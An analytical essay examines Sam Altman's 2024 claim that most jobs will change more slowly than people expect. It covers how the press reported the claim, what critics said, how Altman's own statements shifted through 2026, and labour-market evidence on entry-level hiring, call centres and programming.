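# Sam Altman's claim that most jobs will change more slowly than most people think

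## What the essay says about jobs and how its first critics answered

On 23 September 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, posted an essay called "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website. In it he predicts that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think", and says he does not fear that people will run out of things to do. He also writes that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost every field, is possible within "a few thousand days". The two forecasts cover roughly the same years and are in tension, because AI that outdoes people at nearly everything would seem to leave little reason for jobs to change slowly.

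Nine days after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced in *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and that more than 250 million people used ChatGPT every week. O'Brien (2024) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding* that the venture capital firm Thrive Capital led the round, with backing from Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank. O'Brien described the money as part of the company's shift away from its nonprofit roots.

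In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) argues that deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, worked, and that it improves predictably as developers add computing power and data. He expects AI models to act soon as personal assistants that carry out tasks on their own. Eventually, he says, each person could have a team of virtual experts, and later AI will help build better AI. He predicts "massive prosperity" if people build enough chips and power supply. Otherwise, he warns, AI will be scarce, cause wars and be mostly a tool for the rich. He repeats that all these changes will come gradually. He discusses jobs only in the last two paragraphs, as his one example of a downside.

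### The wording of the jobs passage

Altman opens the jobs passage (the sentences on labour markets and the lamplighter comparison that follows them) by conceding that he expects AI can bring about "a significant change in labor markets (good and bad)" within the next few years. The timing is loose, and expecting that AI *can* do something is weaker than expecting that it will. He doesn't specify the bad changes and never mentions job losses, the obvious candidate.

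After conceding that the labour market could change significantly, Altman writes that most jobs will change more slowly than most people think. Both statements can be true because "most jobs" allows for many exceptions. In a country with 160 million jobs, about as many as the United States has, 70 million could change very quickly without making the claim false, and that would be enough to change the labour market significantly.

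Altman says most jobs will change more slowly "than most people think", but he gives no survey, date or number for what most people think, so nobody can check the claim without first finding out what they expected. If most people expect AI to transform their work within three years and it takes six, he would be right, but six years would still be very fast. If most people expect hardly any change, he is predicting even less, which is hard to square with the "significant change" in the first half of his sentence.

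The meaning of the claim also depends on whether "change" refers to a job's tasks, the job as a whole, or the number of people employed. Take an insurance office with ten claims clerks, each of whom reads claims, checks policies, writes to customers and telephones the difficult ones. The office gives the letters to an AI system. Each clerk has lost one task, or piece of work within the job, but there are still ten clerks with the same title. A year later the AI system does the policy checks too, and the clerks spend most of the day on the telephone. The job is now very different, but the office still employs ten clerks. Then two clerks retire and the office doesn't replace them. Employment there has fallen by a fifth without any dismissals. Employment in the whole country may not have fallen if the two people who would have filled those posts find work elsewhere.

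This change was quick when measured by tasks, but slow when measured by the number of clerks until the retirements, and it did not show up in the national unemployment rate. Altman's word "change" most naturally refers to the content of jobs, but several reporters read it as a promise about whether the jobs would exist.

The claim about things to do is even looser. Altman writes that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and adds in brackets that these things may not look like "real jobs" to us today. "No fear" describes his state of mind, not a probability, and "things to do" need not be paid work. The remark in brackets could mean that people will earn a living at occupations that would seem frivolous to us, or that much of what they do will be unpaid and their money will have to come from somewhere else. The lamplighter paragraph favours the first reading because its comparison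 is with jobs that people hold now, but Altman's wording doesn't commit him to either.

Altman gives one reason for his confidence, that people have an innate "desire to create and to be useful to each other." This is plausible enough as a claim about human motives, but a person's wish to be useful doesn't settle whether anyone will pay for the help. He also expects AI to amplify people's abilities, which assumes that their own contributions will still matter.

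Altman then turns to the lamplighter, who lit street lamps by hand. He writes that people a few centuries ago would have seen many of today's jobs as "trifling wastes of time", but that nobody now wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who saw the present would find its prosperity unimaginable. He wants the reader to conclude that we are as badly placed to judge future work as those people were to judge ours. Even if history supports him, the comparison covers the past few centuries and the next hundred years, while his claim about pace concerns the nearer future. A lamplighter's great-grandchildren could be far richer than he was whether his trade vanished in five years or in fifty.

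### "A few thousand days"

Altman's superintelligence forecast is more hedged than its reputation suggests. He writes that "it is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)" and that "it may take longer". Both hedges apply to the date, but he is "confident" that superintelligence will arrive. He does not define the term.

Counting from 23 September 2024, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 4,000 in September 2035. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, went as far as 5,000 days, or mid-2038. VentureBeat used 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, and remarked that this was much sooner than the five years most experts gave. That would mean June 2027, but "a few thousand" means more than one thousand. On any ordinary reading, the earliest date is around 2030, and the phrase could easily cover the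 five or six years after that.

For a sense of scale, Tom Wheeler (2024), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote that about two thousand days had passed since OpenAI introduced GPT-1, its first large language model, in June 2018. The actual number was closer to 2,300. He worried that as machines become more capable, people have less and less time to deal with the changes that follow.

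### How reporters altered the text

News reports often changed the wording of these sentences. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) reported Altman as saying that the world "will have" superintelligence in a few thousand days, though its next paragraph added that the wait might be slightly longer. The headline of Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* made a comparison that Altman never made, and Morris likewise wrote that superintelligence could come sooner than many people expect. The only thing Altman compares with people's expectations in the essay is the pace of change in jobs, which he thinks will be slower than people expect, so the headlines would have given readers the opposite impression of him.

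Press reports mostly made the essay's claims about jobs more reassuring. According to heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, Altman was convinced that the changes would be "much slower" than most people think and that there would still be "jobs for everyone". Altman wrote only "more slowly", and "things to do" rather than jobs. (heise's English text is a machine-assisted translation from German, so the "much" may come from the translation.) SiliconANGLE presumed a future in which "jobs are plentiful" and reported Altman as saying that disruption to the labour market "will be ironed out", but he promises neither. VentureBeat made the essay gloomier, writing that he mentions people losing jobs to AI, which he does not.

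The "wastes of time" line was the most misread. Altman's point is that people in the past would have thought little of our jobs. Morris turned this into a prediction that our jobs will look like wastes of time in the future, and heise did much the same. The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective said he was lamenting that lamplighting was a waste of time. All three versions miss his argument, which depends on present-day jobs being worthwhile even though earlier generations would have thought little of them. A ChatGPT translation in *Sam Altman最新雄文*, an article on the Chinese business site Cyzone, gets the direction of the comparison right. It also keeps the word "possible" in the superintelligence sentence, but changes "can cause" to "will" in the sentence on labour markets.

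### The first critics

Most of the early criticism was about the superintelligence forecast and Altman's motives for publishing it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, circulated a corrected copy of the essay and called it "a sales piece, not a work of science", SiliconANGLE reported. Ed Zitron, who runs the public relations firm EZPR, dismissed the essay as drivel and "vague over promises". SiliconANGLE replied to Marcus that the essay hadn't seemed to claim to be science. That's fair, but Altman's claim about the pace of job change is still supported only by his own assertion.

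Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* contrasted Altman's confidence with the doubts of three groups. Some technical experts thought OpenAI's approach would not solve the remaining problems alone, some investors doubted that profits would come soon enough to justify the valuations, and many ordinary users still wondered what the fuss was about. Axios also complained that Altman did not try to answer the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn on its makers, but it gave labour-market disruption only one clause. Steven Levy, in a Wired column that LeadingAge Ohio (2024) reprinted as *No, Sam Altman, AI Won't Solve All of Humanity's Problems*, found the opinions familiar from countless interviews and wondered why Altman felt the need to distil them that week.

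Others guessed at why Altman had published the essay. Axios wrote that OpenAI's pending funding round gave him "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become. VentureBeat reported the same suspicion but noted that he had published on his own site, not the company's. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, listed a coming breakthrough, the recent launch of OpenAI's o1 model, the funding round, or just some free time as possible reasons. After the round closed, Karpf (2024), who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, argued in *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* that OpenAI's main product was stories. He placed the essay in a line of Silicon Valley promises running from the dot-com boom through nanotechnology to cryptocurrency. As evidence that OpenAI's technology lagged behind its stories, Karpf quoted Altman's admission that o1 seemed more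 impressive on first use than after more time with it.

The suspicion about motive is reasonable, though it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. It also explains some parts of the essay better than others. A company raising billions has good reason to talk up superintelligence and prosperity. It has less reason to tell investors that most jobs will change slowly, since much of the commercial case for AI depends on it soon doing a lot of people's work. If the claim about pace served a purpose, it was more likely aimed at the public and lawmakers. Karpf wrote that such stories "keep regulators and regular people sidelined" while the builders build. Some of the commentators heise surveyed also connected the essay with efforts to regulate AI.

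Fewer replies addressed jobs directly. Heise reported that some critics found Altman too vague about how the labour market would change, and the essay supports that criticism, since he describes no mechanism and names no occupation. A hostile BGR column paired the essay with an earlier remark by OpenAI's technology chief that some of the jobs AI destroys maybe shouldn't have existed in the first place.

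The blog post *Where Sam Altman Gets It Terribly Wrong*, published a couple of weeks after the essay, disputed its lamplighter example. The author cited a 2014 Deloitte study in which 87.7 per cent of people had no passion for their work, and the anthropologist David Graeber's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent are in jobs they know to be of no value to society, and bet that at least some of them would gladly light lamps instead. The author admits that this can't be proved, and disliking one's job doesn't mean wanting to be a lamplighter. Still, the figures raise a problem for the essay's claim that there will be plenty to do, because much of it could be work that people would rather not do.

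*Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, by Chris McKay, was the most careful early answer on jobs. McKay edits Maginative, an AI news site that promotes training in the use of AI, and admired Altman's essay overall. McKay objected that the lamplighter was also surrounded by unimaginable prosperity in his own day and "just didnt have access to it", so what matters is how widely people share the gains. McKay only "slightly" disagreed with the pace claim, accepting that most jobs may change more slowly than people think. But McKay argued that AI was hitting knowledge work disproportionately, and that economies like that of the United States depend heavily on such work. Knowledge work itself might stay largely the same while the ways of doing it quickly went out of date. McKay offered no figures for this, but identified a particular group of workers for whom the pace claim might turn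 out to be wrong, which the claim had lacked.

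## What Altman said about jobs before and after the essay

Altman had been writing about technology and jobs for a decade before "The Intelligence Age" and has often returned to the subject since. He has nearly always predicted that some occupations will disappear and that people will eventually find new work. He has changed his view of how fast this will happen several times, so his claim about pace is the least settled part of the essay's passage on jobs.

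### Before the essay

In January 2014, almost two years before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman told readers of *Technology and wealth inequality* to assume that computers would replace effectively all manufacturing and most "rote work". If society could not find a new kind of work for billions of people, he wrote, it would face "a new idle class", and governments would have to give those people money. He estimated that a basic income of $15,000 a year for every American adult would cost about $3.5 trillion. But he also saw reason for optimism, because the people who lost manual jobs to the steam engine "found other things to do". The essay's lamplighter argument, made ten years later, is similar but leaves out a qualification he included in 2014: "If really great AI comes along, all bets are off". By 2024 he was confident that such AI was coming.

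By 2021 he was running OpenAI and sounded more alarmed. He opened that year's essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, by writing that socioeconomic change was "coming sooner than most people believe". In 2024 he said that most jobs would change more slowly than most people think. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since one is about society and the other about most jobs, but in 2021 he expected changes in work to drive the change in society. He predicted that software would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within the next decade, and do almost everything in the decades after that. Once AI was powerful enough, the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero, and most people would end up worse off unless public policy adapted. He proposed taxing companies and land to share out the wealth. If pay falls that far,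 his later claim that people will have things to do is much less comforting.

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Altman talked more about jobs disappearing. In May 2023 he told a Senate hearing that AI would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create much better ones, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI*. The next month, Fortune (2023) reported, he said that AI was for now more likely to make workers "dramatically more efficient" than to replace them, and that demographic trends pointed to a shortage of workers anyway. But he told The Atlantic that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop," a remark that Fortune (2024) dates to July 2023.

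In the same Atlantic profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, he expected far better jobs to replace the old ones but admitted he didn't know what they would be. He suspected that people would always prefer a human for some jobs, such as teaching. The interviewer found this hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for AI tutors. He also told young people in South Korea to expect the future to happen "faster than the past".

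Six months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Altman took a different tone. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "will change jobs much less than we all think" (VentureBeat, 2024). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. VentureBeat noted that he had softened since OpenAI's board fired and rehired him two months earlier. The Davos remark is bolder than anything in the essay's jobs passage because it concerns how much jobs will change. The essay, published eight months later, claims only that the change will be slow.

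### From the essay to the end of 2025

In *Three Observations*, posted in February 2025, Altman repeated almost word for word his claim that "We will find new things to do". He again warned that these may not look like today's jobs, and added that some industries would change very little. In "The Gentle Singularity", posted that June, Altman (2025) expected whole classes of jobs to go away, but thought the world would get richer so quickly that governments could consider policies that had never been realistic before.

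Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had said that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That same month, Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, disagreed with him on stage at a live recording of the podcast Hard Fork. Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* summarised their reason: technology takes longer to spread into actual use than Amodei was suggesting. The essay had left out this explanation. According to Barchart, Altman still warned in the interview of "real pain" and of whole categories of jobs going away.

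In July 2025, Altman spoke at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington. Lichtenberg (2025) quoted him in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says* as saying that "entire classes of jobs will go away", that entirely new ones would come, and that "No one knows what happens next". Altman specifically named customer support as work that AI would take over completely.

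Less than two months later, his company described the same occupation quite differently. OpenAI's *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025) accompanied the launch of a jobs platform and a certification scheme meant to reach 10 million Americans by 2030. In the paper, the customer support agent becomes a "Customer Care Specialist", who has ChatGPT sort requests and draft replies but still makes the decisions. OpenAI counted about 2.86 million customer service representatives. The company wrote that workers should be able to trust that AI assistants are there to "empower—not replace" them, and that it couldn't predict "X jobs by Y date". It labelled its job sketches "illustrative, not predictive", so they don't formally contradict Altman, but the speech and the paper together leave it unclear which future OpenAI expected for call-centre workers.

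Also in September, Altman made the remark that is hardest to reconcile with the pace claim. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that, by a historical average someone had given him, about half of all jobs change significantly every 75 years. His "controversial take" was that AI would bring "punctuated equilibria", a term from evolutionary biology for long stability broken by bursts of rapid change. Much of the usual turnover would happen in a short period, although the long-run rate would not differ much from the historical one. At a steady rate, half of all jobs in 75 years is about 7 per cent a decade. If thirty years' worth of change arrived in five, a fifth of all jobs would change in that time. The claim about "most jobs" might still technically hold, because the other four-fifths would not change, but Altman was forecasting a sudden change that readers would not expect from the essay.

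In October Altman returned to the long-term outlook with a variant of his lamplighter example. A farmer of fifty years ago, he said, might look at what people do today and deny that it was "real work". In December he told Jimmy Fallon on *The Tonight Show* that "the rate at which jobs will change over may be pretty fast" (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*). He had "no doubt" that people would find new jobs. His worries were about the transition, and he described himself that month as "not a long-term jobs doomer".

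### "Delighted to be wrong"

At the investment firm BlackRock's infrastructure summit on 11 March 2026, Altman said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if people in many current jobs struggle to "outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI. He didn't think anyone knew what to do about it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, also reported that Altman predicted "a painful adjustment" over the next few years and complained that almost every company making layoffs blamed AI, whether or not AI was the cause. Altman had already written in 2021 that even more power would shift from labour to capital. Futurism's *Honest Man* called his concern "purely cosmetic", on the grounds that OpenAI had made no commitment to workers' welfare and gave them no representation in its governance.

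On 26 May Altman spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the fullest account. Altman said that OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology when they launched ChatGPT, but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talked about, but he defended his earlier warnings and said that the risk might still prove real.

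Altman explained the change by saying that he had let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails, then gone back to answering some himself because he found that people care about dealing with people. He concluded, without citing employment figures, that AI would not replace the human interaction many jobs require.

By August he had a different explanation. He told the podcaster David Senra that "the economy just has so much inertia" because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) quotes him as saying that this would make the transition "smoother and slower", that he was grateful for it, and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". A preference for human contact, his earlier explanation, could protect some jobs for good, whereas inertia only delays their loss. An insurer that keeps its old claims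 software out of habit will eventually replace it or lose business to a competitor that already has.

In an October interview with Stanford's business school, Altman said that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, but not as quickly as many people expect (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z*). His claim about pace was nearly the same as in the essay two years earlier, but he now said that AI would eventually take over many more jobs.

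These admissions don't contradict Altman's 2024 forecast that most jobs would change more slowly than most people thought, though it seems odd that he was surprised in 2026. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that in 2024 most people expected AI to eliminate 20 per cent of entry-level office jobs by mid-2026, Altman expected 10 per cent, and the real figure was 2 per cent. He would have been right that most people expected too much, even though his own estimate was also far too high. His forecast was also only about "most jobs", which left room for entry-level office jobs to go quickly.

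Another possibility is that his fears dated from the launch of ChatGPT and had faded by the time he wrote the essay. His remarks about a burst of change in September 2025 and a "pretty fast" changeover that December make this harder to believe. More likely, he never had a firm view of the pace. In the essay he set himself apart from "most people", but in August 2026 he put himself among those who had expected too much too soon. Even if jobs do change more slowly than most people think, his claim is weak evidence that he understood the labour market better than they did.

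### Reversal or evolution

Many reporters treated the Sydney remarks as a reversal. Time's article, *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, contrasted them with his earlier statements that AI would probably replace most of the jobs people do today and that entire categories would be "totally, totally gone". Fortune (2026) said they reversed his June 2025 warnings about entry-level roles. But in that same month of 2025, he and Lightcap rejected Amodei's forecast about those roles. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that Altman had admitted he was wrong that AI would wipe out entire categories of jobs, but his quoted words concern only how many entry-level white-collar jobs had gone "by now". Kruger, in *Sam Altman backtracks on AI job apocalypse predictions*, reported that Altman still thought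 customer support jobs could vanish.

In *AI's big messaging pivot*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) saw "more evolution than revolution" in Altman's statements about jobs. He argued that Altman had once seemed to share the common belief that AI would make most people obsolete, but in recent years had consistently said that it would destroy many occupations and create new tasks. Smith quoted the essay's line about things to do as evidence. He wrote on 5 May, three weeks before the Sydney talk, in response to Altman's recent statements that AI's purpose is not to take people's jobs and that AI chief executives who predict job losses are "tone-deaf".

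Altman's record supports Smith about the long run, and Altman's view has been consistent for longer than Smith suggests, since he was already citing the steam engine in 2014. The reporters have a better case about pace, although May 2026 was only one of several changes. In 2021 Altman said change would come "sooner than most people believe." In 2024 he said it would be slower, in 2025 he said it might come in a burst, and in 2026 he returned to saying it would be slower.

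Altman's mix of views also makes him hard to classify. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) sorts prominent voices into three camps. He and Amodei are listed among "the alarmed", who expect AI to substitute for a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. That fits Altman's forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but the alarmed also expect too few new jobs to make up for the losses, and he has predicted the opposite for years. On that point he fits with "the excited", who expect AI to create more work than it removes. His talk of inertia resembles the argument of "the patient", who think adoption will take decades. Tawil's paper came out in April 2026, a month after the BlackRock speech and a month before Sydney, and the alarmed label suited Altman better then than it would have in June.

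Smith also suspected a commercial motive. Polls showed Americans turning strongly against AI, politicians of both parties were looking for ways to restrict it, and some people in Washington were talking about nationalising the leading companies, so Smith argued that it made sense for the industry to tell people they would keep their jobs. By Smith's account, Anthropic had also recently overtaken OpenAI in revenue and valuation, and Altman could present OpenAI as the human-friendly alternative. Smith noted that OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles mentioned AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the 2018 version. He still welcomed the new message because he thought that people who kept repeating it might start building AI that helps workers.

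The timing gives the suspicion some support. Reuters reported that at the time of the Sydney talk, OpenAI was weeks away from confidentially filing to go public, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion. But commercial interest can't explain everything Altman has said about jobs. His hope that people would find new work is older than OpenAI, and he was disputing Amodei's forecast almost a year before the planned filing. Commercial interest better explains which of his beliefs he stressed to each audience. In March he told an infrastructure summit that people may struggle to outwork the machines, which also gives a reason to buy more of them. In May, as the public was turning against AI, he told a bank's conference that the human part of work would last.

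## Whether jobs have changed more slowly than people expected

Testing Altman's claim about pace requires evidence of what people expected around 2024 and of how much jobs have changed since. His own changes of mind don't settle the question. The best evidence of expectations would be a 2024 poll asking workers how soon they expected AI to change their jobs. Forecasts by named experts are a rougher guide, since experts are not "most people", but they include numbers and dates.

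*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites two very different forecasts. In 2025 Amodei forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment reaching 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years, or under 1 per cent in all. Acemoglu's figure concerns output, but an economy that gains so little from AI has probably not reorganised much work around it. Altman's claim was fairly likely to prove right if most people expected change as fast as Amodei forecast, but if they expected as little as Acemoglu did, it could prove right only if jobs hardly changed at all.

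Amodei's five years run to 2030, so his forecast could still come true, but unemployment was far below his range in early 2026. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report for OpenAI, sorted American occupations into four groups by how AI might affect them. Unemployment in the first quarter was between 3.2 and 5.1 per cent in every group.

The answer also depends on whether one measures headcount, hiring or the content of the work, which can change at different speeds, as in the insurance office with ten claims clerks. Many studies start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A highly exposed occupation may lose no jobs, because exposure measures only what is technically possible.

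### Fewer people hired, few dismissed

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the United States was missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the number of such jobs at about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that would have been created if the earlier trend had continued, so that part of the estimate depends on assuming it would have. The researchers found that employers had mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off.

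The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The starting date supports this warning, since ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023 and few employers could have reorganised around it. The Burning Glass Institute nonetheless subtitled the report "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", a stronger claim than that warning supports. Job postings give better evidence for AI's role. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly moved in the broader economy. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall of 1.5 million, that is about 1 per cent of American jobs.

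Customer support, which Altman singled out in 2025, should be among the first occupations to show heavy losses. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, call centre headcount was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the most recent drop was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office work before ChatGPT, but has since stalled or shrunk while other white-collar work kept growing, so a general slump probably doesn't explain the decline. Half of the workers who leave call centre jobs in these countries move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

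Still, a decline of 5.3 per cent in more than two years is slow for an occupation with so bleak a forecast. In the Philippines, outsourcing employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI may even be helping. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. If an American firm moves its support desk to Manila because AI reduces the language barrier, jobs move from the United States to the Philippines, which would fit Revelio's finding that the decline began in rich countries.

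The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, through June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since November 2022 had fallen about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15 per cent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

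The gap came from hiring, since young people in exposed jobs were not leaving them at a higher rate. The decline was also largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or rose in those where they mainly use it to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. By a second measure, which compares only the most and least exposed groups, young workers' employment diverged by 18 percentage points. The difference halves to 9 points when they adjust for how many graduates each occupation employs, and it then narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. Demand for graduates may have weakened for other reasons, or AI may substitute for the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys,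 and some of the divergence predates ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

This is consistent with studies that find little effect on the whole workforce. In the ADP sample, employment rose about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Suppose an exposed occupation has 1,000 workers, 80 of them young. If the young group shrinks by 11 per cent and the older group grows by 5 per cent, the occupation loses 9 young workers, gains 46 older ones and ends up nearly 4 per cent larger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, as further evidence that exposed jobs have not declined widely. Total employment is the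 right measure for a claim about "most jobs", but a new graduate who relied on it would overestimate their chances of being hired.

Evidence from Denmark weakens the case for blaming AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, and found no effect on earnings or hours. They could rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. Young workers in exposed occupations were losing ground in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut back on them no more than other workplaces did.

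That result weakens the case against AI but does not settle it. About 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots on the job even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, so the comparison group was also exposed to AI. Firms may also stop hiring juniors before they adopt AI, because they expect it to do the work soon. The records end in December 2024, and AI has since moved from answering questions to carrying out long tasks.

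The same survey found that the content of work was already changing. Among chatbot users, about 17 per cent at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 per cent at workplaces that did not. People may also be doing more work from outside their own occupations. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* analysed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users and found that 16.8 per cent of work-related messages concerned tasks from someone else's occupation. A salesperson, for instance, might explore customer data that once went to an analyst. Messages are a poor guide to working time, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its product broadens jobs, but employment statistics would not show this kind of change.

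### Software development

Programming is the hardest test of Altman's claim, because programmers already use AI daily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of code changes each engineer completed per month. The study tracked 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

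The announcement made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept rising with practice. The company approached its target only in the tenth month. In its own labels, the company by then attributed about 90 per cent of changes to AI, up from almost none before the announcement. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality had not visibly suffered.

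This was an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on how much AI the developers could use, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. Even here, the gains were mostly in newer code, with almost no gains in older code. But the job itself changed quickly at this company, where programmers went from writing most code by hand one summer to supervising a machine that wrote it the next spring.

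AI tools have increased coding activity much more than the amount of software that reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. Successive generations of tools raised coding activity by a cumulative 40, 140 and then 180 per cent. Yet developers who used AI started only 50 per cent more projects and put out 30 per cent more releases than those who didn't, according to MIT Sloan. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

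Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it, and extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. A standard production formula shows how strong a brake this is. Let $C$ be coding and $H$ the human work around it, both starting at 1 and carrying equal weight (a simplification). Output is then

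$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the exponent comes from $1 - 1/0.25 = -3$. Raising $C$ to 2.8, which is 180 per cent more coding, lifts output by only 24 per cent if $H$ stays the same. Unlimited coding would lift it by 26 per cent.

For people already in the occupation, then, the work changed quickly but the job survived. People trying to enter it have done worse. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, faced a job market as tough as in a major recession.

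### Why jobs lag behind the technology

The spread of a technology into actual use, which economists call diffusion, can lag far behind what the technology can do. Richmond estimated this gap for ChatGPT. In the occupations most at risk of automation, AI could in principle help with tasks that take up 90 per cent of working time, but the use OpenAI observed in late 2025 covered 23.8 per cent. The estimate counts only consumer ChatGPT accounts, so it excludes company systems and rival products and overstates the gap.

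Part of the lag comes from habit and the work of reorganising, which Altman has called inertia since August 2026. The developers in a study by He and colleagues had unlimited access to tools and an explicit order from management, and still needed most of a year to adapt.

AI also leaves some work unfinished. The forum post *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* attributes the slow automation of call centres mainly to the technology not being ready. A few companies dismissed their agents and rehired them soon after.

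In other occupations, the obstacle to change is the need for a person to be accountable for the work. Court reporters, who transcribe legal proceedings, are among the workers most exposed to AI, but most American jurisdictions still require a person to certify each transcript.

Finally, lower prices can attract more customers. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for a service by 10 per cent and the price falls by the same amount. If customers then buy 15 per cent more, employment rises by about 3.5 per cent, since 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035. If they buy only 4 per cent more, employment falls by about 6 per cent. The outcome depends on the service. Cheaper firefighting doesn't lead to more fires, but a small business that could never afford custom software might order some once the price falls.

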